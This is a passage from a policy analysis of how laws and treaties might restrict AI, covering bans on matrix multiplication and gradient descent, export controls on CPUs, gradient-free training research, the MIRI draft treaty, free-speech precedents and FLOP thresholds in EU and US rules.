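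A law can regulate speed, as the defenders say, but measurements suggest that removing the matrix circuits alone would achieve less than "restricting matrix multiplication" implies. Domke and colleagues tested Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, with and without its matrix units, which are circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in one step. The units made pure matrix multiplication 7.6 times as fast but BERT training only 3.4 times as fast, and some of the gain came from using shorter numbers. Newer chips devote more of their area to these circuits, so the difference they make has probably grown. Still, a slowdown by a factor of three or ten would make AI more expensive, not impossible. Most of the remaining difference between a data-centre chip and a gaming card is in memory and in the links between chips.

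The redesign would also make games look worse or run more slowly, because it would remove the matrix units from gaming cards. Those units now do the upscaling and noise removal that Microsoft built its new functions for. The effect would have been smaller when games drew everything by conventional means.

### When ordinary processors crossed the line

American export controls show how a rule about matrix multiplication can cover hardware that nobody meant to restrict. In 2022 and 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted the sale of fast AI chips to China. Its list of intended chip types included graphics processors but not central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run operating systems and databases. But the legal test mainly measured speed, so a fast enough CPU would also meet it.

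*A Growing Yard*, an August 2024 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, reviewed more than 900 AI chip products and found that some CPUs appeared to need a licence for export to China. Tesla's D1 and three versions of Tachyum's Prodigy appeared to need a full licence. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon server processors appeared to need one under a faster procedure. Tesla designed the D1 for training AI, so the Xeons are a better example of chips restricted by accident.

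These CPUs crossed the line because their designers had added matrix units. In a typical AI server, one CPU directs four or more AI chips and passes data to them. The transfers cause delays, which matter when a user is waiting for an answer. Programs that split work between two kinds of chip are also harder to write. A CPU that can multiply matrices quickly avoids both problems. Alibaba's cloud division was advertising Xeons as an alternative to AI chips for running models, and Naver, a South Korean company, was replacing some Nvidia chips with them. As far as the researchers knew, customers used these CPUs mainly for inference rather than training.

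The export rules measure speed by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, times the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Makers of CPUs rarely publish the first figure, so CSET calculated it as operations per core per cycle, times the number of cores, times the clock speed. (A core is one of the largely independent processors on a chip, and the clock speed is how many cycles it completes each second.)

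A server processor with roughly the specifications of Intel's largest fifth-generation Xeon might have 64 cores, each with a matrix unit that performs 2,048 operations per cycle on 8-bit numbers. At 2.9 billion cycles per second, the processor would perform 2,048 × 64 × 2.9 billion, or about 380 trillion, operations per second. Multiplying by 8 bits gives a TPP of 3,041, a little under a fifth of an H100's.

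| Same 64-core processor | Operations per core per cycle | Clock (billion cycles per second) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix unit on, boosted clock | 2,048 | 2.9 | 3,041 |
| Matrix unit on, basic clock | 2,048 | 1.9 | 1,992 |
| Matrix unit off, boosted clock | 256 | 2.9 | 380 |

The first two rows describe the same chip with the same settings. Processors have a base clock speed and a higher "boost" speed that they can reach when they are cool enough. CSET used the boost speed for all cores where the maker published one, but noted that the government hadn't settled which speed to use. One threshold in the 2023 rule combined a TPP of 2,400 with a test of performance per unit of chip area, so the choice of speed could decide whether this processor needed a licence.

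The last row shows why compliance is easy. With its matrix unit off, each core uses an older circuit that handles rows of numbers and performs an eighth as many operations. This puts the processor far below all of the limits, but it still runs databases and websites just as well, because they don't use the matrix unit. The manufacturer also doesn't need a new design. Intel had already disabled a similar circuit on its 2021 Alder Lake processors, first through microcode, the low-level software built into a chip, and later by physically cutting it off. CSET expected American companies to do the same for the Chinese market. A regulator would want the physical method, since a software setting is easier to reverse.

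If the government's aim is to keep fast AI hardware out of China, this kind of compliance does little to undermine that aim. But a processor with its matrix unit turned off can still multiply matrices, so the rule only limits how fast it does so.

CSET saw drawbacks to both exempting and controlling CPUs. Exempting them would let Chinese companies run their models on Xeons and save their scarce AI chips for training. Controlling them might push Chinese customers towards domestic suppliers, when 27% of Intel's revenue came from China. Controls on CPUs would also be harder to enforce than controls on AI chips. Under the rules, chip factories must look more closely at any design with over 50 billion transistors and a special kind of fast memory, and CPUs rarely have that memory.

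### Models that avoid multiplying

Some researchers have designed language models that do very little multiplication, mainly to save energy and memory. An ordinary model's weights can be numbers such as 0.37, but a "ternary" model's weights can only be −1, 0 or +1. Suppose a unit has the inputs 0.5, 2 and −1.2, and the weights +1, 0 and −1. The computer adds the first input, skips the second and subtracts the third, which gives 0.5 − (−1.2) = 1.7. With ordinary weights, a single layer with 2,048 inputs and 8,192 outputs, an example from *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026), would need about 17 million multiplications for every token.

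The best-known ternary model, BitNet b1.58, has 2 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 4 trillion tokens, and it performs about as well as comparable ordinary models. Other researchers convert existing models. *FairyFuse* (2026) presents software that runs converted models on ordinary CPUs without multiplying by the weights, and *RoleQ* (2026) describes a new conversion method.

Whether a ban would cover these models depends on its wording. *RoleQ* aptly refers to "multiplication-free matrix products". If the law defined matrix multiplication as mathematicians do, by multiplying rows by columns, ternary models would fall under it, since multiplying by −1 is still multiplying. A law that counted multiply-and-add steps, or restricted the circuits that perform them, would miss most of their computation. Even specialists use the terms loosely. *Reservoir Computing inspired Matrix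 Multiplication-free Language Model* (2025) explains an earlier design called MatMul-free LM with a diagram in which one symbol stands for "ternary matrix multiplication".

Optical chips raise a related problem because some multiply matrices by passing light through adjustable components, without performing floating-point operations. Mickeler and colleagues note that the matrices in the largest models are still too big for these chips.

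Ternary weights help much less with training than with inference. Training needs three matrix multiplications for each network layer. One of them computes the gradient for the weights by multiplying errors by inputs, neither of which is ternary. At least a third of the arithmetic in these layers would therefore remain ordinary matrix multiplication, unless someone found a different way to train.

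It is also unclear how well the approach works for very large models. BitNet is tiny compared with leading models, which can have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) re-examined a published comparison of ternary models with only 60,000 parameters and found that its conclusions needed qualifying. With more training, a ternary transformer recovered the performance it had lost, but two older kinds of network did not. The paper leaves open whether this pattern holds even at a million parameters. The evidence doesn't suggest that a developer could now switch a frontier model to ternary weights without any loss. But researchers have made this progress without legal pressure, and a ban on multiplying would give every large developer a reason to work on the approach.

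### Science on AI circuits

Someone drafting a rule might still try to protect science by exempting double precision, the number format simulations have traditionally used. It stores each number in 64 bits, or about 16 decimal digits, while AI can use 16, 8 or even 4 bits. In 2020, a rule on low-precision matrix multiplication would have separated AI from simulations fairly well.

Since then, chipmakers have been cutting back double-precision circuits to make room for AI circuits. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) compares two Nvidia chips of the same generation. The B200 performs about 40 trillion double-precision operations per second, and the later B300 only about 1.3 trillion. Scientists who buy the newer chip have a strong incentive to use its AI circuits instead.

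They can do so with a technique called the Ozaki scheme, which breaks long numbers into short ones. A calculator that could multiply only single digits could still find 23 × 45 by working out 2 × 4, 2 × 5, 3 × 4 and 3 × 5, putting each result in the right decimal place, and adding 800 + 100 + 120 + 15 to get 1,035. The original Ozaki scheme does this with whole matrices, and a newer version uses remainders from division so that it needs fewer multiplications. Nvidia added the technique to its standard mathematics library in October 2025. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) extends it to circuits that handle only 4-bit numbers.

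Matsuoka directs Japan's RIKEN Center for Computational Science and co-wrote the 2020 study that found little matrix multiplication in scientific programs. He now argues that 8-bit matrix multiplication could do most of the computation in the main types of matrix-heavy scientific calculation, with some exceptions. He bases this on a mathematical model of chip performance and has not yet published the measurements that would test it.

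Świrydowicz and colleagues did measure the technique, but only on matrix multiplication by itself. On an Nvidia chip with weak double precision, it multiplied very large matrices up to 80 times as fast as the native circuits. On AMD's own chip, which has kept strong double precision, it was at most three times as fast, was slower than the native circuits for small matrices, and needed up to three times as much memory. They conclude that the technique suits only the small part of scientific computing that already consists of large matrix multiplications. Matsuoka expects programmers to rewrite much of the rest in that form.

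If Matsuoka is right, scientific simulations will increasingly look like AI to anyone monitoring which circuits a chip uses. Even if AMD's researchers are right, exempting double precision would no longer protect the scientists who do depend on matrix multiplication, because Nvidia's library can now do their calculations in the low-precision arithmetic that the rule restricts.

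## Restricting gradient descent and other training methods

A rule restricting training methods would be narrower than one restricting matrix multiplication, because it would cover only computations that change a model's parameters. Gradient descent is the obvious target, since developers use it to train leading models. But engineers and statisticians also use it for work unrelated to AI, and researchers have found ways to train models without it.

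### Gradient descent outside AI

The French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy described gradient descent in 1847 for calculations in astronomy. Its simplest use is fitting a curve to measurements. Suppose x is the weight hanging from a spring and y is how far the spring stretches. Finding the best w in y = wx by gradient descent measures the spring's stiffness, using the same steps that train a one-parameter model. Statisticians fit many larger models the same way.

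Engineers use gradients to design things such as aircraft wings. A program calculates how drag would respond to each small change in the wing's shape, then changes the shape to reduce drag. Many weather services also use gradients before each forecast, to adjust millions of numbers describing the current atmosphere until they fit the latest observations. They get the gradient by working backwards through the weather model, as developers do through a neural network. A ban on gradient descent would therefore make weather forecasts worse, and limiting the ban to "an AI's parameters" would again raise the problem of defining AI.

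Neither version would stop anyone with a copy of an existing model from using it, because inference doesn't change the model's parameters. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models, as of mid-2025, whose training had exceeded the limit in their draft treaty. Developers had released many of them openly. Scher's group accepts that nobody can stop people from running these models, and aims only to prevent large modifications to them.

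This is one of their reasons for wanting to act early. If an existing model is dangerous to run, a rule on training comes too late, and controls on inference would be more invasive than controls on training. In August 2025, they thought existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence, but much stronger models have come out since.

### Training without gradients

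A computer can also improve a model by trial and error. Take y = wx again, with w = 1 and a training example of x = 2 and y = 6, where the gradient of the squared error is −16. The program can test w = 1.1 and w = 0.9 instead of calculating the gradient directly. These values give squared errors of 14.44 and 17.64. Dividing the difference, −3.2, by the 0.2 between the two values of w gives −16 again.

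A model with billions of parameters would need billions of such trials for a single update, so the program instead nudges all the parameters at once in a random direction and checks whether the model improves. Evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1960s, test many randomly altered copies of the model and then move the parameters towards those of the copies that scored best.

It is debatable whether evolution strategies count as "gradient-based". Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) proved in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that, under certain conditions, the update approaches the true gradient as the model grows. A developer charged under a law against gradient-based training could argue that the computer never calculated a gradient, and a prosecutor could reply that it estimated one.

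Training a model from scratch without gradients works badly so far. In *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute*, Ma, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a 355-million-parameter language model with and without gradients for the same number of steps. With gradients, its error score fell below 3.0, which is roughly equivalent to guessing the next token from 20 equally likely options. Without them, the score got stuck near 8.5, equivalent to guessing from about 4,900.

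This is because a random nudge measures the slope in only one direction out of hundreds of millions. On a scale where 1 means the estimate points exactly along the true gradient and 0 means it is no help, the formula that Ma and colleagues use gives about 0.00004 for this model. Averaging more trials improves the estimate, but a bigger model needs more trials, and each trial takes more computing. According to *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026), the computing needed per update to keep the estimate equally accurate therefore grows with the square of the model's size. The paper's main comparison used models of 8.44 million parameters. A model a thousand times as large, still small by current standards, would need a million times as much computing for each update.

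They reduced the problem by splitting the model into parts that learn separately. With the same computing budget, a two-part model reached an error of 1.76 on their measure, compared with 2.00 to 2.11 for undivided models trained without gradients. Sarkar and colleagues instead used up to 1,048,576 altered copies of the model per update. Their small language model slightly outperformed a gradient-trained one, but it took about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and the gradient-trained model used a plain form of gradient descent that works poorly for transformers.

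### Gradient-free fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a finished model without gradient descent is much easier than training one from scratch that way. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Evolution strategies beat two standard gradient-based methods on all seven models. One was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the better answers.

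Ma and colleagues explain that fine-tuning can be easier because developers can restrict it to a small share of the parameters. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qiu and colleagues changed every parameter and still needed only 30 altered copies per update. They suggest that only a few directions matter much in a model that has already learned a lot.

Other researchers have found a smaller advantage for evolution strategies, or none. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the Countdown test on two of the same models and added three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, tested a newer 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks, and evolution strategies did better on all four when they ran for long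 enough.

| Countdown experiment | Model | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 78.6% | 74.5% |

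For the same models, the first two teams' GRPO results differ far more than their results for evolution strategies. Much of the disagreement therefore probably comes from how well each team set up GRPO. Abdi and colleagues write that evolution strategies came within three or four percentage points of GRPO, but their Llama result on Countdown shows a gap of 22 points.

Evolution strategies can also weaken abilities a model already had. When Hoy and colleagues used them to train their model on the four tasks in turn, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the score of the model trained with GRPO rose slightly. The random nudges had moved the parameters roughly a hundred times as far as GRPO had, mostly in directions irrelevant to the task. Abdi and colleagues also found that the model lost earlier skills. This would matter more to a company that sells a general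 assistant than to someone who wants a model to do one thing.

Gradient-free methods need much less memory too, since the computer doesn't have to store the data needed for working backwards. *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) gives figures of about 60 gigabytes for a 30-billion-parameter model, compared with 600 for ordinary training. A machine that can only just run a model could therefore also modify it. The machines in a group need to exchange little more than scores, so slow connections are enough. That weakens one enforcement idea in the MIRI draft, linking chips with cables too slow for training but fast enough for inference.

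A law that named only gradients would thus miss gradient-free fine-tuning, which is already practical, although gradient-free methods are not yet a practical way to create large models. The law could also be hard to apply to methods that combine gradients with gradient-free trials. Ma and colleagues used such trials to decide how far to move each parameter, and gradients to decide in which direction. This cut the time a 770-million-parameter model needed to reach a given error from 7.5 hours to 3.9. The trials would run on idle inference machines, although the experiment only simulated those machines.

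### The MIRI draft's definition of training

The MIRI draft avoids this gap by defining a training run as any computation that optimizes an AI's parameters by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". It lists pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as examples, along with large searches over a model's settings if they update its parameters. This wording clearly covers evolution strategies and the mixed methods.

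The definition also works well with a limit on computing. Testing a million altered copies is part of the process that optimizes the parameters, so that arithmetic should count towards the total. A developer who stopped using gradients to avoid the law would reach the limit much sooner.

A restriction on training methods wouldn't cover every way of improving a model. Better prompts don't change parameters, and the draft explicitly excludes prompting from its list of methods for creating frontier models. Averaging the parameters of two fine-tuned models is a less clear case. It changes the parameters, but a simple average involves no search and arguably no learning. Hoy and colleagues found that blends of their two kinds of fine-tuned model often did as well as either original, or better. Averaging takes so little computation that a limit on computing power wouldn't restrict it even if a court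 decided it was training.

### The approved-technique list

For training runs above 10^22 FLOP, the draft also limits developers to techniques on a list kept by the treaty's technical body. Before starting such a run, developers must hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site then check the code against the list, and both must approve the run in writing. The technical body can also approve small changes in advance, so that engineers don't have to stop for a new decision on each one.

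A list of banned techniques would be out of date as soon as someone invented a new one, whereas a list of permitted techniques would make developers wait for approval before using a new one. A list of permitted techniques would also help expose secret research, because an unfamiliar algorithm in the code would be evidence that someone had been working on better methods.

The draft doesn't specify what would be on the list or how finely it would divide techniques. Sarkar and colleagues changed the form of the random nudges in evolution strategies, which made training large models about a hundred times as fast. If the list had only the entry "evolution strategies", that improvement might pass without review. If it specified every detail, a hospital might need permission for a routine change to a diagnostic model. The technical body could grant exceptions for medicine, but the hospital would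 still have to wait for one.

Below 10^22 FLOP, developers can use any technique, but a separate part of the treaty restricts research at any scale. A student who trains a small model with an unlisted method could therefore still break the law if the purpose was to find a better way to train general-purpose AI.

### What the research article prohibits

Article VIII restricts research on four subjects:

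- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable, or dramatically cheaper to develop;
- ways to train across scattered machines outside monitored facilities, or to evade the computing limits;
- better manufacturing of AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

Officials would classify each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled, with controlled activities allowed to continue under monitoring. The ban on assisting prohibited research covers funding, teaching and publishing it. The article permits and encourages work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

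The gradient-free experiments suggest how hard the classification would be. Chaubard and colleagues divided a model into parts that train on separate GPUs without exchanging anything. This resembles the second subject on the list, but the model is far too small to be dangerous. Qiu and colleagues studied arithmetic puzzles and shorter answers, which sound harmless, but they also write that evolution strategies "may be a necessary ingredient for superintelligence", which could make an inspector doubt that the work is harmless.

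Each country would need an agency to explain the rules to researchers, punish violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries. Internationally, the United States and China would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Whistleblowers could get asylum.

Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people are critical to the most advanced models. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice. Those researchers would matter if the next important method needed little computing.

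### Why the authors want it anyway

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they consider it necessary because AI also improves through better algorithms, so a limit on computing power alone would gradually lose its effect. A sudden breakthrough could weaken the limit with almost no warning, and an approach other than deep learning might need far fewer chips.

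They argue that without the restriction, home computers would eventually become powerful enough to be dangerous, and governments would have to monitor them. They consider such monitoring morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, and see restricting the work of a limited number of specialists as less intrusive. The argument depends on dangerous AI becoming trainable on home computers, and someone who doubts that will see only the harm the restriction does to science.

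The restriction could do a lot of harm. Researchers often can't tell beforehand whether an idea will improve a medical model or every model, and a ban on teaching would affect university courses. The paper argues that the restriction can be fairly narrow, with negligible damage outside AI, but concedes that it might have to be "somewhat broad within AI". It cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to avoid certain dangerous genetic experiments. This shows that scientists sometimes accept limits, but those limits were voluntary, whereas the treaty would impose penalties.

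Existing algorithms would also remain available. Four of the teams that tested evolution strategies have published their code, and no treaty could recall every copy. This limits the treaty only partly, because it mainly aims to stop people from discovering and sharing methods that don't exist yet. The authors expect most researchers to obey the law and want steady jobs, so they suggest starting with funding and publication. That would probably slow progress considerably, but it would do less to stop a government that wanted to continue in secret.

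### Secrecy and the First Amendment

The main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about making atomic weapons and producing their fuel secret by default. This principle, known as "born secret", can apply even to information that comes from a private company. Scher and colleagues would give their treaty's research division a role like that of the US agency that decides what counts as a nuclear secret.

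The comparison is limited because in 1946 the government already controlled most of the relevant knowledge, while AI methods are in textbooks and in the code of many companies. The paper acknowledges that this makes a ban harder and that the constitutionality of "born secret" is unresolved. In 1979 a judge temporarily blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could consider it.

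Scher and colleagues also cite the US export rules that restricted encryption until 1996. Those rules are a doubtful model, because they were challenged in court in *Bernstein v. Department of State*. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the government treated such software as a munition and required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence first. In 1996 a federal judge held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules.

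In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it told judges to also consider what the code can do. In February 2026, a third court ruled against Defense Distributed, which publishes files for making guns, in its challenge to New Jersey's restrictions. The decision set out a test for how far the First Amendment protects code. American law therefore protects some code strongly, but it does not protect every program as strongly as printed text.

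These cases are about sharing code. They would probably do little to help someone who wanted to run a prohibited training job, since a limit on running a machine regulates conduct rather than speech. A ban on publishing research is much more vulnerable. A paper that explains an algorithm in English and equations is speech even if a court decides that software isn't, and the Supreme Court has said that a treaty can't override constitutional rights. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with a cut in government funding and a ban on publication. The government could make the cut fairly easily, but the ban would face a serious legal challenge.

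### Plan A's opposite rule

Under Plan A, as Scott Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten, a company that trained a model would have to release the research behind it, though not the parameters. The MIRI draft might prohibit releasing that research. Any other company with enough computing power could then use the research to build a comparable model. The plan controls chips to limit how powerful models become, and uses openness to stop one company or government from gaining all the power.

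The plan forecasts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power. It also forecasts less of a race to find new algorithms, because nobody could profit for long from keeping one secret. Alexander is less confident, because a government might adopt the plan's ban on releasing the parameters of new models without its requirement to publish algorithms. That would concentrate power instead of spreading it.

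Compliance would be difficult to check here too, since a company could publish a vague account that left out the most important step. But inspectors would have an advantage over those looking for secret research, because Plan A requires data centres that train AI to be able to prove what code they are running. An inspector could compare that code with the published description.

The two proposals differ mainly over whether someone is likely to find a way to build dangerous AI with little computing. If so, Plan A would give the method to everyone, including people whose computers nobody inspects. If major advances will keep depending on large clusters, publication is much safer, and the MIRI draft would restrict scientists for a smaller benefit. Nobody can settle this in advance, but a mistaken ban on research would be easier to reverse than a mistaken publication, because a government can't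 withdraw an algorithm once it is public.

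## Capping the size of a training run

A regulator who can't keep up with new training methods can instead count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Apart from export controls on chips, most enacted rules based on computing power use this total, measured in FLOP, to decide which developers must document, test or disclose something. So far, only proposed treaties would cap the total.

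### Why legislators count FLOP

More computation in training has usually produced more capable models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, cites a comparison of 231 language models in which those with larger training runs tended to make smaller errors at predicting text. Particular skills are harder to foresee. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when their scores jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers.

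Basing the limit on FLOP also has practical advantages. Developers have to plan their computing in advance, so they know the approximate total before the model exists and can be tested. The total rises with both the size of the model and the amount of training data, so legislators can set one limit instead of two. A high enough limit doesn't affect students and small companies, because they can't afford to reach it.

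### Estimating the total

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition on the forward pass, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass adds 4, for a total of 6. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Those are roughly the specifications of Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024.

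The number of parameters alone would be a poor guide to the size of a training run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a model with 3.8 billion parameters whose training took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another, with 600 million parameters, took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens.

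The formula counts all of a model's parameters for every token, but many newer models use only some of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the figure Scher and colleagues use. Counting all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25, about 18 times too high.

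A developer can also estimate the computation from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, training a language model used a total of 370,000 hours on H100 chips. At half their top speed, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts either method, as long as the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. Erben and colleagues would require both, because a large gap between the two results would point to a mistake or a false report.

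### What each line triggers

Llama 3 70B falls on different sides of the lines that legislators and treaty drafters have chosen.

| Line (FLOP) | Where it applies | What crossing it triggers | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI draft | Monitoring: a report beforehand, and approval by American and Chinese inspectors | Over |
| 10^23 | EU guidelines | Disclosure: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | Over |
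| 10^24 | MIRI draft | Prohibition | Over |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Monitoring: notice to the Commission, risk testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | Under |
| 10^26 | California, New York and Illinois | Disclosure: mainly safety information and reports of serious incidents | Under |

A company could therefore sell the same model in Europe after some paperwork, and it would have no obligations under the three state laws. Under the MIRI treaty, however, anyone who trained the model would be breaking international law.

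The European Commission set the 10^23 FLOP threshold, which doesn't appear in the AI Act. The Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of things it can do, which is hard to check, so the Commission chose a figure typical of models with a billion parameters. The model must also be able to generate language, or to produce images or video from text, and it doesn't count if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission's examples of models outside the definition include ones trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech, play chess or forecast the weather. The MIRI draft has no such test, so a weather model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would be illegal under the treaty unless its technical body granted an exception.

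A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to be among the most advanced and so to pose a "systemic risk". The developer must estimate the total before the main training run starts and notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the line. It can dispute the presumption, for instance with benchmark results, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards added to the model don't count as evidence against the presumption, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk.

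Officials can also designate a model below the presumption's threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking these rules since August 2, 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment postponing other parts of the Act left these rules on their original timetable.

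California's law covers general-purpose models trained on broad data with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York and Illinois use the same compute threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the catastrophic risks the California law addresses, including an incident that kills or seriously injures 50 people or does $1 billion in damage.

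### Ceilings in treaty proposals

People who want a treaty disagree by a factor of a thousand about how large a training run it should allow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the limits in four proposals from 2025: the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute.

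| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Prohibited above | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^22 | 10^24 | Prohibited above 10^23 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No figure | 10^25 | No figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 | 10^27 | Licence for changes that increase capability, whatever the FLOP |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 | 10^27 | No figure |

*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* also limit the speed of computing clusters.

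The figures reflect different aims. Epoch AI, which tracks the size of training runs, has listed 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, most of them from before mid-2025. The largest with a compute estimate is xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A ceiling of 10^27 would have allowed Grok-3 with a licence, so it would mainly prevent much larger runs. The MIRI ceiling is 460 times lower than Grok-3's total and would stop developers from repeating runs they have already completed.

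Scher and colleagues chose a figure below the state of the art to leave a margin for better algorithms. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits forced the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of warships. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can recall a published model the way a navy can scrap a ship. They also describe their numbers as guesses that need more study.

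### What counts towards the total

The effect of a 10^25 FLOP limit depends on which operations are included. The European Commission uses two different counts. For its 10^23 threshold, it includes only arithmetic that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. For its 10^25 threshold, it uses a "cumulative" total, which covers nearly all the computation that made the model more capable.

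The simplest choice in counting operations is how to treat number precision. Suppose a training run performs 8 × 10^23 operations. The Commission would count 8 × 10^23 whether the numbers had 8, 16 or 32 bits. The MIRI draft uses the raw total or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. If the conversion is proportional to the number of bits, as in the export-control measure TPP, the run would count as 1.6 × 10^24 in 32-bit arithmetic and would be illegal under the draft. In 8-bit arithmetic, the equivalent would be 4 × 10^23, so the raw total would apply. A developer therefore couldn't halve its total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

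California's wording covers integer operations as well as floating-point ones, whereas the AI Act refers only to floating-point operations. A developer who trained a model partly with integers could argue that those steps don't count in Europe, although the Commission's instruction to count all operations equally suggests that it would disagree.

Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model, such as by fine-tuning it, takes on a provider's duties if its own training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For Llama 3 70B, a third is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train it on 5 trillion more tokens. The Commission concedes that few modifications are currently that large. The duties cover only the modification, unless the original model posed a systemic risk. In that case, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

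If the company can't find out or estimate the original total, the limit becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. This can make the limit oddly strict. Had Meta kept Llama's specifications secret, a company fine-tuning it might have faced a limit of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, 1/63 of the limit for a company that knew the total.

California instead adds the computing power used for modifications to the original total. A model that took 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP to train would exceed the state's threshold after another 2 × 10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning. The state's earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, treated fine-tuning above 3 × 10^25 FLOP as creating a separate model, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

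The MIRI draft treaty is much stricter. Its limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would let a developer train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 240 billion more tokens. According to Erben and colleagues, DeepSeek used about a fifth of the computing for its reasoning model R1 on post-training. If the total was 4 × 10^24 FLOP, as Scher and colleagues estimate, R1's post-training used about eight times the treaty's limit.

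The drafting of the post-training limit needs more work. Scher and colleagues intend the limit for models that predate the treaty, but the article applies it to every post-training run. A new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP of pre-training and 2 × 10^23 of post-training would stay below the general ceiling but still break the post-training limit. The draft also doesn't specify whether successive runs on one model count together toward the limit. If they don't, a developer could carry out 20 runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP each, none of which needs approval, and reach a total of 1.8 × 10^23.

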